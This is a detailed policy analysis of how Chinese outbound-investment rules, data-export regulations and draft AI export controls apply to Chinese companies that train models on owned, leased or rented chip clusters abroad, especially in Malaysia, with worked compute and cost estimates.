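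The duty to report setbacks now also covers cases in which a foreign government demands technology or data from a Chinese investor or forces it to sell assets. The NDRC had cited such demands when it published a draft in August, according to Caixin's *China's Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026). If Malaysia ordered a Chinese-owned data center to hand over customer records, for example, Beijing should hear about it from the owner.

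### Does renting count as investing?

Neither Order 837 nor the 2017 measures mention server leases or cloud services, so whether the rules cover these depends on the definition of investment. Buying ordinary cloud services almost certainly falls outside that definition, because the customer pays for a service and acquires no rights in the provider's company or machines.

An operating lease, in which the owner takes the equipment back at the end, is harder to classify. The lessee acquires a right to use particular machines, but the 2017 measures' list of examples mentions rights of use only for land. For companies and other assets, it refers to ownership and management rights. The Chinese text makes the same distinction. This suggests that a long lease on a plot in Johor counted as investment and a lease on the servers there did not.

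One can also argue for the opposite reading. The list was not exhaustive, and one item covered controlling a foreign asset "by an agreement, a trust, or any other means". A company that leases a whole cluster for most of its useful life, decides what runs on it and keeps everyone else out has a good deal of control over it. Order 837 has no list of examples that might narrow its definition. The definition ends with "other related rights and interests" in foreign companies and assets, according to the bilingual text in Sinocism's *State Council Regulations on Outbound Investment*. The law firm Han Kun, in *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》新规速递* (2026), thinks the definition covers nearly all the main ways of investing.

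The narrower reading is still more likely for a plain lease. Every version of the definition requires the investor to contribute assets, provide financing or do something similar, and paying monthly rent only weakly fits that description. Order 837 also covers cross-border trade in services under separate rules. Under the 2017 measures, companies could ask whether a project needed a filing, and officials had to answer promptly.

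The terms of a lease could affect whether it counts as an outbound investment. An option to buy the chips when the lease ends could give the tenant a claim to ownership. The definition lists guarantees as a means of investing, so a guarantee of the rent by the parent in China could also count, but only if the parent acquired some right in return.

The payments to Megaspeed show that a customer can provide far more than rent. The two deposits recorded in March 2025 total $3.64 billion, about 12 times the $300 million threshold. A refundable deposit for future computing services looks like an advance payment. Press reports also describe a loan secured on Megaspeed's Malaysian business, which comes much closer to investment because the lender provides financing and receives a right in a foreign company. Alibaba could reply that a lender wants repayment rather than ownership. Alibaba's parent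 company is also in the Cayman Islands, so officials would have to find a mainland investor behind the Singapore company that dealt with Megaspeed.

A short rental requires even less filing. Renting 2,400 chips for a month at an assumed $2 per chip per hour costs about $3.5 million, roughly 1 percent of the $300 million threshold. The Chinese developer in the suitcase case did register a Malaysian company, which counts as investment. But an offshore holding company owned the Malaysian company, and the 2017 measures would not have required an NDRC report for a small subsidiary of a foreign company. If the rental was not investment, Article 13 of Order 837 would not apply to the engineers' trip either, though the ordinary export rules on data and technology still would.

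### One project, built or rented

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to put about 4,300 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Johor. At the $70,000 per chip implied by the Aolani deal, they would cost $300 million, not counting the building. Running for a month at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times as much as the short rental. American law would bar the company from buying these chips for its own center, but the Chinese paperwork would be the same for any hardware at this price.

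If the parent company pays for the $300 million center, it files with the NDRC in Beijing, since that amount meets the threshold. It then files with MOFCOM and takes the papers to its bank. If the cost later rises by $60 million, the company would have to amend its record under the 2017 rule on 20 percent changes. It also reports when the center is finished. Officials then know who owns the center, where it is and what it cost.

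The company could instead let its Singapore subsidiary build the center with its own revenue. Under the 2017 measures, the parent would send the NDRC a report and could then proceed. If it brought the cost down to $299 million, it would not have to send the report.

Now suppose the subsidiary rents the same chips from a foreign owner for four years at $75 million a year, or about $2 per chip per hour. The total is again $300 million and the training run is identical. On the narrower reading of the definition, the lease requires no filing.

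| How the company gets the chips | Filing for the project | Money leaving China | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent builds the center | Records from the NDRC and MOFCOM, then a completion report | $300 million | Owner, site, cost and rough size |
| Singapore subsidiary builds it with its own revenue | Report to the NDRC | None | Much the same, but with no decision to make |
| Singapore subsidiary rents the chips | Probably none | None, apart from any capital sent to set up the subsidiary | At most, that the subsidiary exists |

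The forms don't reveal the training run in any of these versions. Even the owner of a recorded data center could argue that switching it from serving customers to training a model was not a major change to the project, since the building and chips stayed the same.

### Large projects and what filings miss

Supporters of the filing system could reply that small projects don't matter much. Leading developers train on clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which cost far more than $300 million. The chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would cost about $2.5 billion. A mainland company that owned such a cluster would have to file or report the investment, no matter which subsidiary paid for it. Splitting the project to stay under the threshold would be risky, because the 2017 measures penalized companies that split projects in bad faith when they applied for a record.

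Outbound-investment filings give Beijing its best information about data centers that Chinese companies own abroad, but ownership is the least useful arrangement for getting Nvidia hardware. The largest known clusters of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use abroad belong to someone else. In ByteDance's case, Aolani spends $2.5 billion and ByteDance pays to use the chips.

Money is also a poor measure of computing. The $300 million threshold has not changed since it was set in 2017, but that amount buys more computing as chips improve. A record of a $500 million investment might be for a battery factory, a few thousand new Nvidia chips, or a much larger number of older ones.

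The filings are more useful for identifying a mainland technology company's foreign subsidiaries. They can also show when the company set them up and how much capital it sent. Chinese companies have more than 50,000 enterprises abroad, according to the Chinese Manufacturers' Association of Hong Kong in *內地對外投資「頂層」新規* (2026). Only a small share of these belong to companies that train large models. An official looking into leases could start with those subsidiaries and question their parent companies.

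### Penalties and compliance

Until 2026, a company risked little by failing to file, at least with the NDRC. Under the 2017 measures, officials could order the company to stop the project and correct the omission, and could issue a warning, but they could not fine it. The more serious consequence was that a Chinese bank would not send the money, but this did not affect a subsidiary that already had funds abroad.

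Order 837 introduced fines for companies that skip a required approval or record filing. The fine is 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the investment, which is $300,000 to $1.5 million on a $300 million center, and officials can also confiscate the company's illegal gains. If the company ignores an order to correct the omission, the fine rises to between 0.5 and 1 percent, it must sell the assets, and the managers responsible pay 20,000 to 50,000 yuan each (about $2,800 to $7,000). Freshfields' *PRC’s first overarching outbound investment regulation* (2026) warns directors and officers about this personal liability.

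Order 837 lists approvals, records and reports as separate duties, but its article on fines covers only missing approvals and records. This leaves a gap for projects funded with offshore money. Under the 2017 measures, the $300 million project funded by a foreign subsidiary needed only a report, and the penalty for failing to file it was an order to do so and perhaps a warning.

Evidence on how many companies comply is indirect. The Hong Kong association points to "net errors and omissions" in China's balance of payments, the item that makes recorded flows of money add up. It has been negative in most years since 2015, which the association takes as a sign that capital has been leaving China through unofficial channels. But the figure also includes ordinary statistical errors and covers every kind of payment, so it can't show how often technology companies fail to file. No published case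 shows officials fining an AI company over an unfiled data center.

Some AI companies may now file more than they have to. Liu Tingting, a lawyer who advises Chinese companies going abroad, told Lim and Loo that it was unclear what counted as a national security matter. She expected companies in AI and robotics to seek approval when in doubt. That would give Beijing information about projects that the rules might not cover.

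If a company fails to file, officials can also ban it from investing abroad, which would stop it from building data centers or setting up new subsidiaries there. But if leases don't count as investment, an existing subsidiary could keep renting chips during the ban.

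## When training data may leave China

A company that rents chips abroad may have nothing to file under the investment rules, but it still has to send its training data to them. Chinese law regulates that transfer no matter who owns the data center. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises the internet and data. Before sending data abroad, a company has to check whether any of it is "important data" or is about identifiable people. If none of it is, the company can send it under these rules.

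### Important data

The Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to important data, which CADE's *China releases updated guidelines on data outbound security management* describes as information that could threaten national security, the economy or public safety if misused. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before sending any amount of it abroad.

Many large collections of industrial data could fit a definition that broad. In March 2024, the CAC narrowed the definition's effect with new provisions (English text in Hao, 2024, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*). Companies must still identify their important data, but they don't need an assessment for data unless a government department or region has told them it is important or publicly listed it as important. A manufacturer can therefore treat its machine records as ordinary data until that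 happens.

A ministry that wanted to keep a certain kind of training data in China could also use this rule to tighten control. It could list the data as important data, and later exports would need an assessment.

By March 2025, companies had submitted 509 items of important data for export review, and the CAC had approved 325, or 64 percent, CADE reports. The other 184 may include items still under review as well as refusals.

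### Personal information

The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers information about identified or identifiable people. The CAC's standard contract excludes anonymized data from this definition and treats some information as sensitive, including biometrics, religious belief, health, financial accounts, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14.

According to China Briefing's *China Releases Certification Measures for Cross-Border Data Transfers*, a company that exports personal information must undergo a CAC security assessment, sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient, or obtain certification from a professional institution. A company that signs the contract also files it with the provincial regulator. The certification measures took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025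 Year in Review* (2026). CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* says they apply to the same volumes of personal information as the standard contract.

The number of people in the data decides which route a company must take. The count starts again every January.

| What the company has exported since January 1 | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
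| Any personal information, if the company runs critical information infrastructure | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information about 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information about 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information about fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
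| Ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

These limits are much looser than the ones they replaced. The CAC's 2022 measures required an assessment once a company had exported data about 100,000 people since the start of the previous year.

The CAC has since changed the procedure but not the thresholds. Under CAC guidance summarized in MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), when a company using a contract or certification crosses the higher limit, the assessment covers everything it sends by those routes, and later transfers must match the assessment's outcome. According to Mok's *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security* (2026), a set of answers from July 2026 dealt with staff data. MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory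 certainty* (2026) describes those answers as clarifying existing rules. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still treats the March 2024 provisions as current.

### Exemptions

Most of the exemptions in the 2024 provisions cover everyday business. For example, a company may send a traveler's details to a foreign hotel, or share staff records with a foreign office if it needs to do so to manage its employees. A training run would rarely qualify, because a company can answer a chatbot user's question without sending the conversation to Malaysia to train its next model.

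The exemption for data that only passes through China is more useful. A company that collects posts from users in Brazil, cleans them in Hangzhou and sends them on to Johor needs none of the three routes, as long as its engineers add no personal information or important data from China, such as posts by Chinese users. A company with a large foreign audience can therefore have its staff in China prepare that audience's data for training abroad.

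Free trade zones can also write their own lists of data that need one of the three routes, and companies in the zone may export anything else freely. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its list in May. Beijing's list is more relevant here because it has a chapter on AI training data. The 2024 edition already had this chapter, and the current edition is Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*.

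For model training, the Beijing list raises the limit at which sensitive data needs an assessment from the national 10,000 people to 50,000 for audio or images and 100,000 for text. Read literally, the list doesn't include ordinary personal information used for training, because the entry with the 1-million-person limit covers only other uses. Officials may not accept that reading. The chapter excludes video, which is presumably subject to the national limits.

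Organizations must still give officials information to use the Beijing list. Only those registered in the city's pilot zones can use it, and they must apply first, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's 2026 filing guide. District officials check the application within ten working days and pass it to the city's regulators for a joint review. The list also counts algorithm source code and "foundation model data" as important data, which overlaps with China's technology export controls.

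### Drives in a suitcase

The 2022 measures cover data that a company collects or generates in its operations in China and provides to someone abroad. Under the CAC's filing guide for standard contracts, a company exports personal information when it sends the data abroad or keeps it on a server in China that someone abroad can search or download from. Processing information abroad about people in China sometimes counts too, for instance when a foreign company serves those people or analyzes their behavior.

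Carrying a drive through an airport moves data out of China just as sending it over a cable does, and the guide treats the transfer itself as an export. So a company has only a weak argument that it hasn't provided the data to anyone if its own engineers keep the drives. In the suitcase case, the engineers also copied the data onto someone else's servers.

The CAC's application form is written for data sent over a network. A company describes how it will send the data, such as over the public internet or a dedicated line, and gives the link's provider and bandwidth. But the form's list of example methods ends with "etc.", so a company could enter hard drives.

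The number of bytes doesn't matter for personal information either. A 100-megabyte spreadsheet with 100 bytes on each of a million people requires an assessment, while 80 terabytes of licensed cartoons, 800,000 times as much data, would require nothing. Under Beijing's list, each person counts once, however often they appear in the data.

Huang and Lin report that the drives in the suitcases held spreadsheets, images and video clips. Any of these could contain personal information, but Huang and Lin don't say what the files showed or whether the company filed anything in China, so the published facts aren't enough to tell whether the trip broke Chinese law. The same developer had taken drives abroad the year before, but the two trips would have counted separately because the count restarts every January. The filing guide forbids companies to split up data to avoid an assessment, though a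 developer that really trained one model each year would have a good defense.

Carrying data abroad on drives makes an unlawful export harder to discover than sending it over a network, which can leave records with a Chinese carrier. With drives, the only records are those the company and its engineers keep.

### Sorting a training set

A large training set usually mixes several kinds of data, and each raises a different legal problem. The table covers cases where a company sends the data from China and no exemption applies.

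| Data | National rules | Beijing's list, for model training |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Assessment if it identifies 1 million people | Assessment if it has sensitive information on more than 100,000 people |
| Licensed text | None for novels or manuals; a news archive is like web text | Same distinction, with the limit for web text |
| User chats | Assessment at 10,000 people if sensitive, 1 million if not | Assessment above 100,000 people if sensitive |
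| Images with faces | Assessment at 10,000 people if the images count as sensitive | Assessment above 50,000 people if sensitive |
| Industrial records | Assessment only if officials have identified them as important data | Assessment if they match an entry on the list |

Public web text may be the hardest case. The standard contract's definition of personal information makes no exception for information that is already public. A crawl of Chinese news sites and forums could easily name more than a million people, so on a literal reading the company would need an assessment. It would also have trouble counting those people. Deleting the names would help only if nobody could identify the people from the remaining text.

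User chats are the clearest case for a filing because the company knows who its users are, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. A popular service would quickly pass 10,000 such users. For images of faces, much depends on how the company uses them, because biometric data is sensitive but a street scene with distant passers-by may not be.

Industrial records often contain no personal information, so whether they can leave China freely depends on whether official lists class them as important data. A factory could probably send its temperature readings abroad freely, but a company could not do the same with road data from more than 100,000 vehicles, which Beijing's list classes as important data in its chapter on self-driving cars.

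If a company sends all of this data as one training set, the strictest requirement applies to the part that triggers it. The company can remove the chats and faces and send the rest, which may be cheaper than an assessment and means the CAC never hears about the project.

### What an assessment would reveal

The application form requires much information that investment filings lack. A company must state the purpose of the export, the amount of data, the number of people whose data is included, and the name and address of the foreign recipient. It must also give the name, physical location and IP address of the sending and receiving data centers. The form has no entry for chips or models.

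A company also submits its own risk assessment report. The CAC's template covers the company's ownership and ultimate controller, its investments at home and abroad, and any other foreign recipients who will get the data later. These documents come from the first edition of the CAC's guidance. The National Law Review's *China Releases Updated Guidance on the Application for Security Assessment* (2025) reports that a third edition simplified the materials in June 2025, so companies may now submit less.

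The CAC would therefore learn from an honest application where the data center is and which Chinese company is using it, but not how large the cluster is. If the company gives "training a language model" as its purpose, the CAC would learn that too.

Even if the CAC knew the exact size of the data, its estimate of the computation used in training would be uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Forty terabytes of English text is about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, at four bytes each. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token. Training on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 10 billion weights and 6 × 10^25 for one with a trillion.

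The same duty to obtain an assessment applies to all four arrangements. Alibaba would need one to send a million users' chats to its own data center in Johor, and ByteDance would need one to send the same number to leased servers. If a company uses an intermediary, the assessment's entry on later recipients should identify the company that runs the machines, which an outbound-investment filing might omit. The developer in the suitcase case would also have had to apply if its data exceeded the limits, even though its project was far below the NDRC's thresholds.

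All of this applies only if the company has data that requires an assessment. If its foreign subsidiary collects public text and licensed books abroad, no data leaves China and the CAC receives no application. A company that sends modest amounts of personal data under a standard contract must still file the contract, so the provincial regulator learns who receives the data.

Police inspections are a newer way for Beijing to learn about data exports. Since October 1, 2026, police have had wider powers to inspect companies that process data, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026). For companies that send data across borders, the inspections cover data classification, algorithm safety and logs of international users. An inspector at a developer's headquarters could find exports the developer never declared, including copies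 of data sets carried abroad on drives.

### Rules that keep some training at home

Chinese companies customize models for Chinese clients inside China, and this is the best evidence that these rules affect where companies train. The Financial Times, in a report reprinted by The Irish Times, cited industry insiders who attributed the practice to a ban on moving private data abroad.

The law is less strict than that, because a company can export private data after an assessment. But a client that runs critical information infrastructure, the systems that officials consider essential to the country, needs an assessment to export even one person's data, unless an exemption applies. Neither the client nor the AI company gains much by applying when a smaller cluster in China can do the job. Clients may also refuse to let their records leave. The report relies on unnamed insiders and gives no example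 of a company that applied and failed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from ordinary caution.

Gu Zhaoqin, a partner at the Chinese law firm Duan & Duan, cites data rules as one reason for AI companies to plan for compliance from the start when they expand abroad, according to Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* (2026). But the rules weren't written with training in mind. Song Yanmin (2026) argues in a Chinese law journal that the legal framework for moving generative AI data across borders is still incomplete. This uncertainty probably keeps more data in China than the thresholds alone would.

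### Does Beijing have a veto?

Companies need data to train models, so one could see the data rules as a veto over training abroad. The CAC can refuse an assessment, and the law gives it broad grounds. Under the 2022 measures, a company must assess whether the purpose of its data export is lawful, legitimate and necessary. An official who wanted companies to use domestic chips could say that training in Malaysia isn't necessary. An approval lasts three years, and the company must keep later transfers within its terms.

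Companies can assemble most pretraining data abroad, which weakens this argument. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns from trillions of words of general text. Much of that text is on the public web, where a Singapore subsidiary can download it. Chinese companies can also buy data. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms sell training data to Chinese labs.

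Beijing has more control over data that exists only in China, such as a bank's records or the conversations of a Chinese chatbot's users. But a company can keep that data in China and use it after pretraining. For example, it can pretrain a model in Johor on data gathered abroad, then bring the weights to Hangzhou and fine-tune the model there on private Chinese data. The data export rules don't apply to weights coming into the country.

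To divide the work this way, the company needs enough chips in China for the later stages, and this need grows as developers use a larger share of their computing on those stages. It also has to keep Chinese data out of the foreign training set, even though the engineers who prepare that set may be in Beijing. They can avoid an export by working remotely on data that stays in Singapore. If they assemble the data in Beijing, as the developer in the suitcase case did, they have to sort it before it leaves China.

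The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can block the export of particular data, but a developer that can do without that data can still train abroad. The rules would most constrain a company whose main advantage is its data about Chinese users.

### Fines for unlawful exports

Chinese regulators enforce these rules. In June 2026 Shanghai's internet regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) against a Shanghai company in the travel group Ctrip. According to the notice, published by National Business Daily (2026), the company had exported personal information unlawfully and failed to meet the assessment requirements. The notice did not describe the data or give its destination. The fine is the highest so far for breaking the data export rules, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026).

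The law lets regulators impose much larger fines in serious cases, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's revenue in the previous year. A company with 100 billion yuan in revenue could be fined 5 billion yuan, or about $700 million. Fines for ignoring outbound-investment rules are small by comparison.

In September the CAC published the case of a Shanghai technology company that had sent users' names, phone numbers, passwords and other details to data centers abroad without an assessment. The company had collected the data through a Windows program, according to *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026). The company was fined and ordered to correct the problem. Conventus Law describes an earlier case, in which a property management company sent guests' accommodation and financial details abroad without using any of the three routes.

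None of these cases involved AI training. The September batch included two AI companies, but both had offered services without a required security assessment, and one had also failed to label AI-generated content. On December 6, 2026, China's cybersecurity police announced that more than 60 percent of the AI companies they had inspected that year had problems with training data, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The problems concerned where the companies got the data and how they labeled and used it.

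The export cases with published details involved apps that sent customers' data abroad. A regulator can find that kind of export by installing the app and watching its traffic. To find an unlawful training set, officials would have to inspect the developer's systems or hear about it from an employee.

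## Export controls on AI models and computing clusters

A company that trains a model abroad sends data, code and technical know-how to the cluster, and sometimes a model it has already partly trained in China. Chinese law treats some of these transfers as technology exports, which MOFCOM regulates. In October 2026 the ministry proposed controls on the largest AI models and on the technology behind large clusters of AI chips.

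### The catalogue

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry keep a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies can export a restricted technology only with a licence. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the catalogue as one of China's three main export control lists. The other two cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

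Every entry has a code, and CSET's translation includes the key. In 266504X, for example, 26 is the year 2026, 65 is the industry and 04 is the entry's place in the sequence. The X means restricted, while a J would mean banned.

Some older entries on the list of restricted technologies already come close to AI training. *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), lists those relevant to AI companies. They include personalized recommendation based on data analysis, as well as networking, parallel processing and software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations, presumably per second. A company needs a licence from the provincial commerce department to export any of them.

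A single H100 is about ten times as fast as the limit in the number formats common in training, and two or three H100s pass it even in the more precise format engineers usually use to rate supercomputers. On a literal reading, a company may already need a licence to export its own software for splitting a training run across thousands of chips. But officials may not read these entries that way, since their codes begin with 08, for 2008, long before anyone built such clusters for AI.

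### What the draft would restrict

Announcement 48, which MOFCOM (2026) and the science ministry published on October 16, proposes to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI. An annex lists them. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex item by item and reports that a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
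- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Early reports gave these numbers with less certainty. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, wrote that the draft left the threshold to be set in the final version, and cited Bloomberg for the parameter count and the ranking. But all three figures also appear in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The compute figure matches one in the AI diffusion rule that Washington dropped in 2025.

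The draft would also ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then offered as a service. According to Yuyuan Tantian, models trained on important data would be restricted whatever their size. Without this restriction, a company that can't send important data abroad could get around the data export rules by training a model on it in China and exporting the weights, which retain some of what the model learned from the data.

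Another entry, 266507X, would restrict technology for clusters with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, or AI chips. Yuyuan Tantian gives high-speed connections between chips and between servers as an example. Other entries would cover AI chip design at 14 nanometers or below and advanced agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. An agent system would be restricted if it could break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools.

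The ministries accepted comments until November 15. On October 28, Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on MOFCOM's pages. It is unclear whether the ministries have changed anything since, so the limits discussed here come from the October draft.

### Registering an export

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any technology listed in the annex. The duty also covers exports that a company had begun but not finished by October 16. MOFCOM lists four kinds of transfer:

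- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by assigning a patent
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign person or company the technology's owner or actual controller
- any other case in which MOFCOM tells a company to register.

The duty to register a change of controller would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. The last item is the most flexible because it would let MOFCOM ask for registrations by notice, without waiting for the new catalogue, if it wanted to know about code or models that companies were sending to rented clusters.

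To register, a company gives basic information about itself and the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. The full form may require more, but the announcement doesn't mention chips, data centers or the amount of computing. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register, so officials would have to rely on the underlying laws to impose one.

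Two well-known developers registered within a week. On October 22, the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian is the only source for the report about DeepSeek.

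ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the announcement describes no step at which officials could refuse. Both companies were also giving finished models to outsiders, so it is unclear from their cases whether a developer has to register when it copies an unfinished model to a cluster in Malaysia for more training.

### From inside China to outside

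In answers published the same day as the draft, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the general test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, then applied that test to the ways companies offer AI abroad.

Installing a restricted model on servers in another country counts as an export. If the risk is "relatively controllable", for example because the servers belong to the company's own foreign cloud, the company can get an automatic licence, which officials grant as a matter of course once the company reports the transfer. Letting foreigners use a model through an app, a website or an API (which lets other companies' software send it requests) is not a technology export, because the weights stay where they are. Installing a lightweight model on users' devices is not a technology export either.

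The automatic licence would also cover sending technology to a computing center abroad that a Chinese company has built and runs itself. Other international work it would cover includes open-source releases, having chips manufactured abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. The spokesperson described the procedure with a four-character phrase that means roughly "report and go".

The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain. This exempts much of the software that developers use for training, because it is open source. A company that has published a model's weights can also send them to a cluster in Johor without a licence.

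The draft is therefore most lenient on computing centres that Chinese companies own, but owning a centre is the least useful way for them to get access to Nvidia's chips. The ministry's answers don't mention renting chips from foreign owners.

### Servers that belong to someone else

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a restricted model and wants to train it further on rented servers in Malaysia. Under the spokesperson's test, the developer exports the model when it copies the weights to those servers. The developer doesn't own the servers, so it has no clear claim to an automatic licence and might need an ordinary one, which officials can refuse.

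The developer could answer that it hasn't given the model to anyone. 刘 and colleagues wrote in April that Chinese regulators were paying less attention to whether a file leaves the country and more to whether someone abroad gains the technology. They consider installing a model on foreign servers risky if a foreign company receives the weights, algorithms or technical documents and can use them. A data center landlord that supplies electricity and repairs machines, but can't read the encrypted weights, gains very little of the technology.

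The draft's general test is whether technology crosses the border, but its more favorable treatment of a company's own cloud suggests that officials also care who can access the technology. These two approaches lead to different answers for the same training run, and the draft doesn't clearly choose between them. A tenant that leases a whole building and keeps everyone else off the machines could argue that its risk is as controllable as that of a company using its own cloud.

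A Chinese company that uses an intermediary would find this argument harder to make, because a foreign company runs the machines. If Alibaba's engineers showed Speedmatrix how to connect more than 10,000 chips using technology developed in China, Speedmatrix would also gain restricted know-how. Nothing in the published records indicates that they did. A customer that uses Nvidia's networking equipment would have less to teach, since that technology isn't Chinese.

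A company might also try to use the provision for joint research with foreign resources. Rented chips are arguably a foreign resource, but the research has to be joint, and the firm renting out the chips isn't usually a research partner.

| Arrangement | Restricted technology that might leave China | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Owned centre | Models made in China, cluster technology | Automatic licence |
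| Leased capacity | Models made in China | Unclear: an ordinary licence, unless officials treat the servers like the company's own cloud |
| Intermediary | Models made in China, and any cluster technology the customer shares | Ordinary licence more likely |
| Short rental | Usually none, if the developer starts a new model | No licence |

### Sending technology to one's own subsidiary

The draft suggests that moving a model to a company's own Singapore subsidiary counts as an export, even though the model stays within the group. Under the draft, the ministry would offer an automatic licence for sending technology to a company's own center abroad, which would be unnecessary if transfers within a group didn't count as exports. The registration list also has no exemption for related companies.

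The outbound-investment rules support this reading, because Order 837 restricts what technology a company may send even to its own projects abroad. The law firm Zhong Lun points out that the order also forbids an investor to "use" restricted technology abroad without permission (中伦, 2026). Officials could apply "use" to technology that reached the foreign subsidiary years earlier, as long as the project counts as an outbound investment.

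Registration is simplest when a subsidiary leases the servers. The mainland parent licenses its code or model to the Singapore subsidiary, which is formally a foreign recipient, and the transfer fits the second item on MOFCOM's list. If the mainland company rents the servers in its own name, there is no licensee, so it would have some reason to think it has nothing to register, even though its model has left China.

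### Code and weights created abroad

Code that engineers write in Singapore originates outside China, so sending it to Johor is not an export under the spokesperson's test. The answer is less clear when an engineer in Beijing writes the code remotely on a server in Johor, because the engineer is using knowledge held in China to create a file that has never been there. Order 837 treats remote technical guidance as a way of transferring technology, but only for companies investing abroad. MOFCOM's October answers don't cover remote work.

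刘 and colleagues warn that when a whole research group relocates, officials may conclude that technology has been exported if a foreign company uses algorithms, training software or documents that the group created in China.

When a company trains a model from scratch in Malaysia, the weights are created there. Copying the finished model to Hangzhou brings it into China, so it isn't an export from China. If the company keeps a copy in Malaysia to serve foreign customers, that copy has never been in China.

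MOFCOM might still consider the model Chinese technology, because the registration duty covers licensing "domestic" technology for use abroad. A mainland parent that owns the rights to the model and employs the people who designed it would have trouble arguing that the technology is foreign. A Singapore subsidiary that owned the rights and had its own researchers would have a stronger case. 刘 and colleagues therefore advise AI companies to decide early which part of the group will do which work.

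Beijing's position is stronger if the model passes through China. A company might train a model in Johor, bring it to Hangzhou to adjust it on Chinese data, and then want to run the improved version abroad. Sending that version out of China is an export, and the company needs a licence if the model is restricted. The licence would be automatic if the company ran the model on its own foreign cloud, but might not be if it used leased servers. The company can avoid this export by doing the final training abroad too, if the data export rules allow it.

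A developer can also send a model abroad before it becomes restricted. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in China and another 5 × 10^25 in Malaysia, the total is above the 10^26 limit, but the model was below it when it crossed the border. The transfer would not need a licence as a restricted model unless the model already had 2 trillion parameters, already ranked in the top ten, or had been trained on important data.

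### How long it takes to reach the threshold

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in a common training format. At 40 percent utilization, the 2,400 chips assumed for the suitcase case perform about 9.6 × 10^17 operations per second and would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Blackwell chips perform between 2.25 and 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the same format, depending on the version. The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would reach the threshold in 32 to 36 days.

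| Cluster, at 40 percent utilization | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2,400 H100s (the short rental) | 3.3 years |
| 4,300 B200s (the $300 million center) | 9 to 10 months |
| 10,000 B200s (the cluster limit) | About 4 months |
| 36,000 B200s (the Aolani plan) | About 5 weeks |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold separates small developers' rentals from the largest leases quite well. The limit for clusters matches that threshold less well. The entry covers only clusters of more than 10,000 chips, so it excludes a cluster of exactly 10,000 B200s, which could train a model past the threshold in a few months. The entry also counts old and new chips equally.

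These times would all double at 20 percent utilization. Training in an eight-bit format, in which the chips are about twice as fast, could halve them if the limit counts every operation alike. An official who knew only the size of a cluster and how long a company had used it could easily misjudge the total number of operations by a factor of two or more.

A model can also meet the parameter test with far less computing. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. At six FLOP per active weight per token, training a model with 2 trillion weights, 50 billion of them active at a time, on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 6 percent of the compute threshold, and the 2,400 H100s could finish the run in about ten weeks.

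At two bytes per weight, that model would fill 4 terabytes, which is three or four of the drives from the suitcases. The model the engineers brought home was far smaller.

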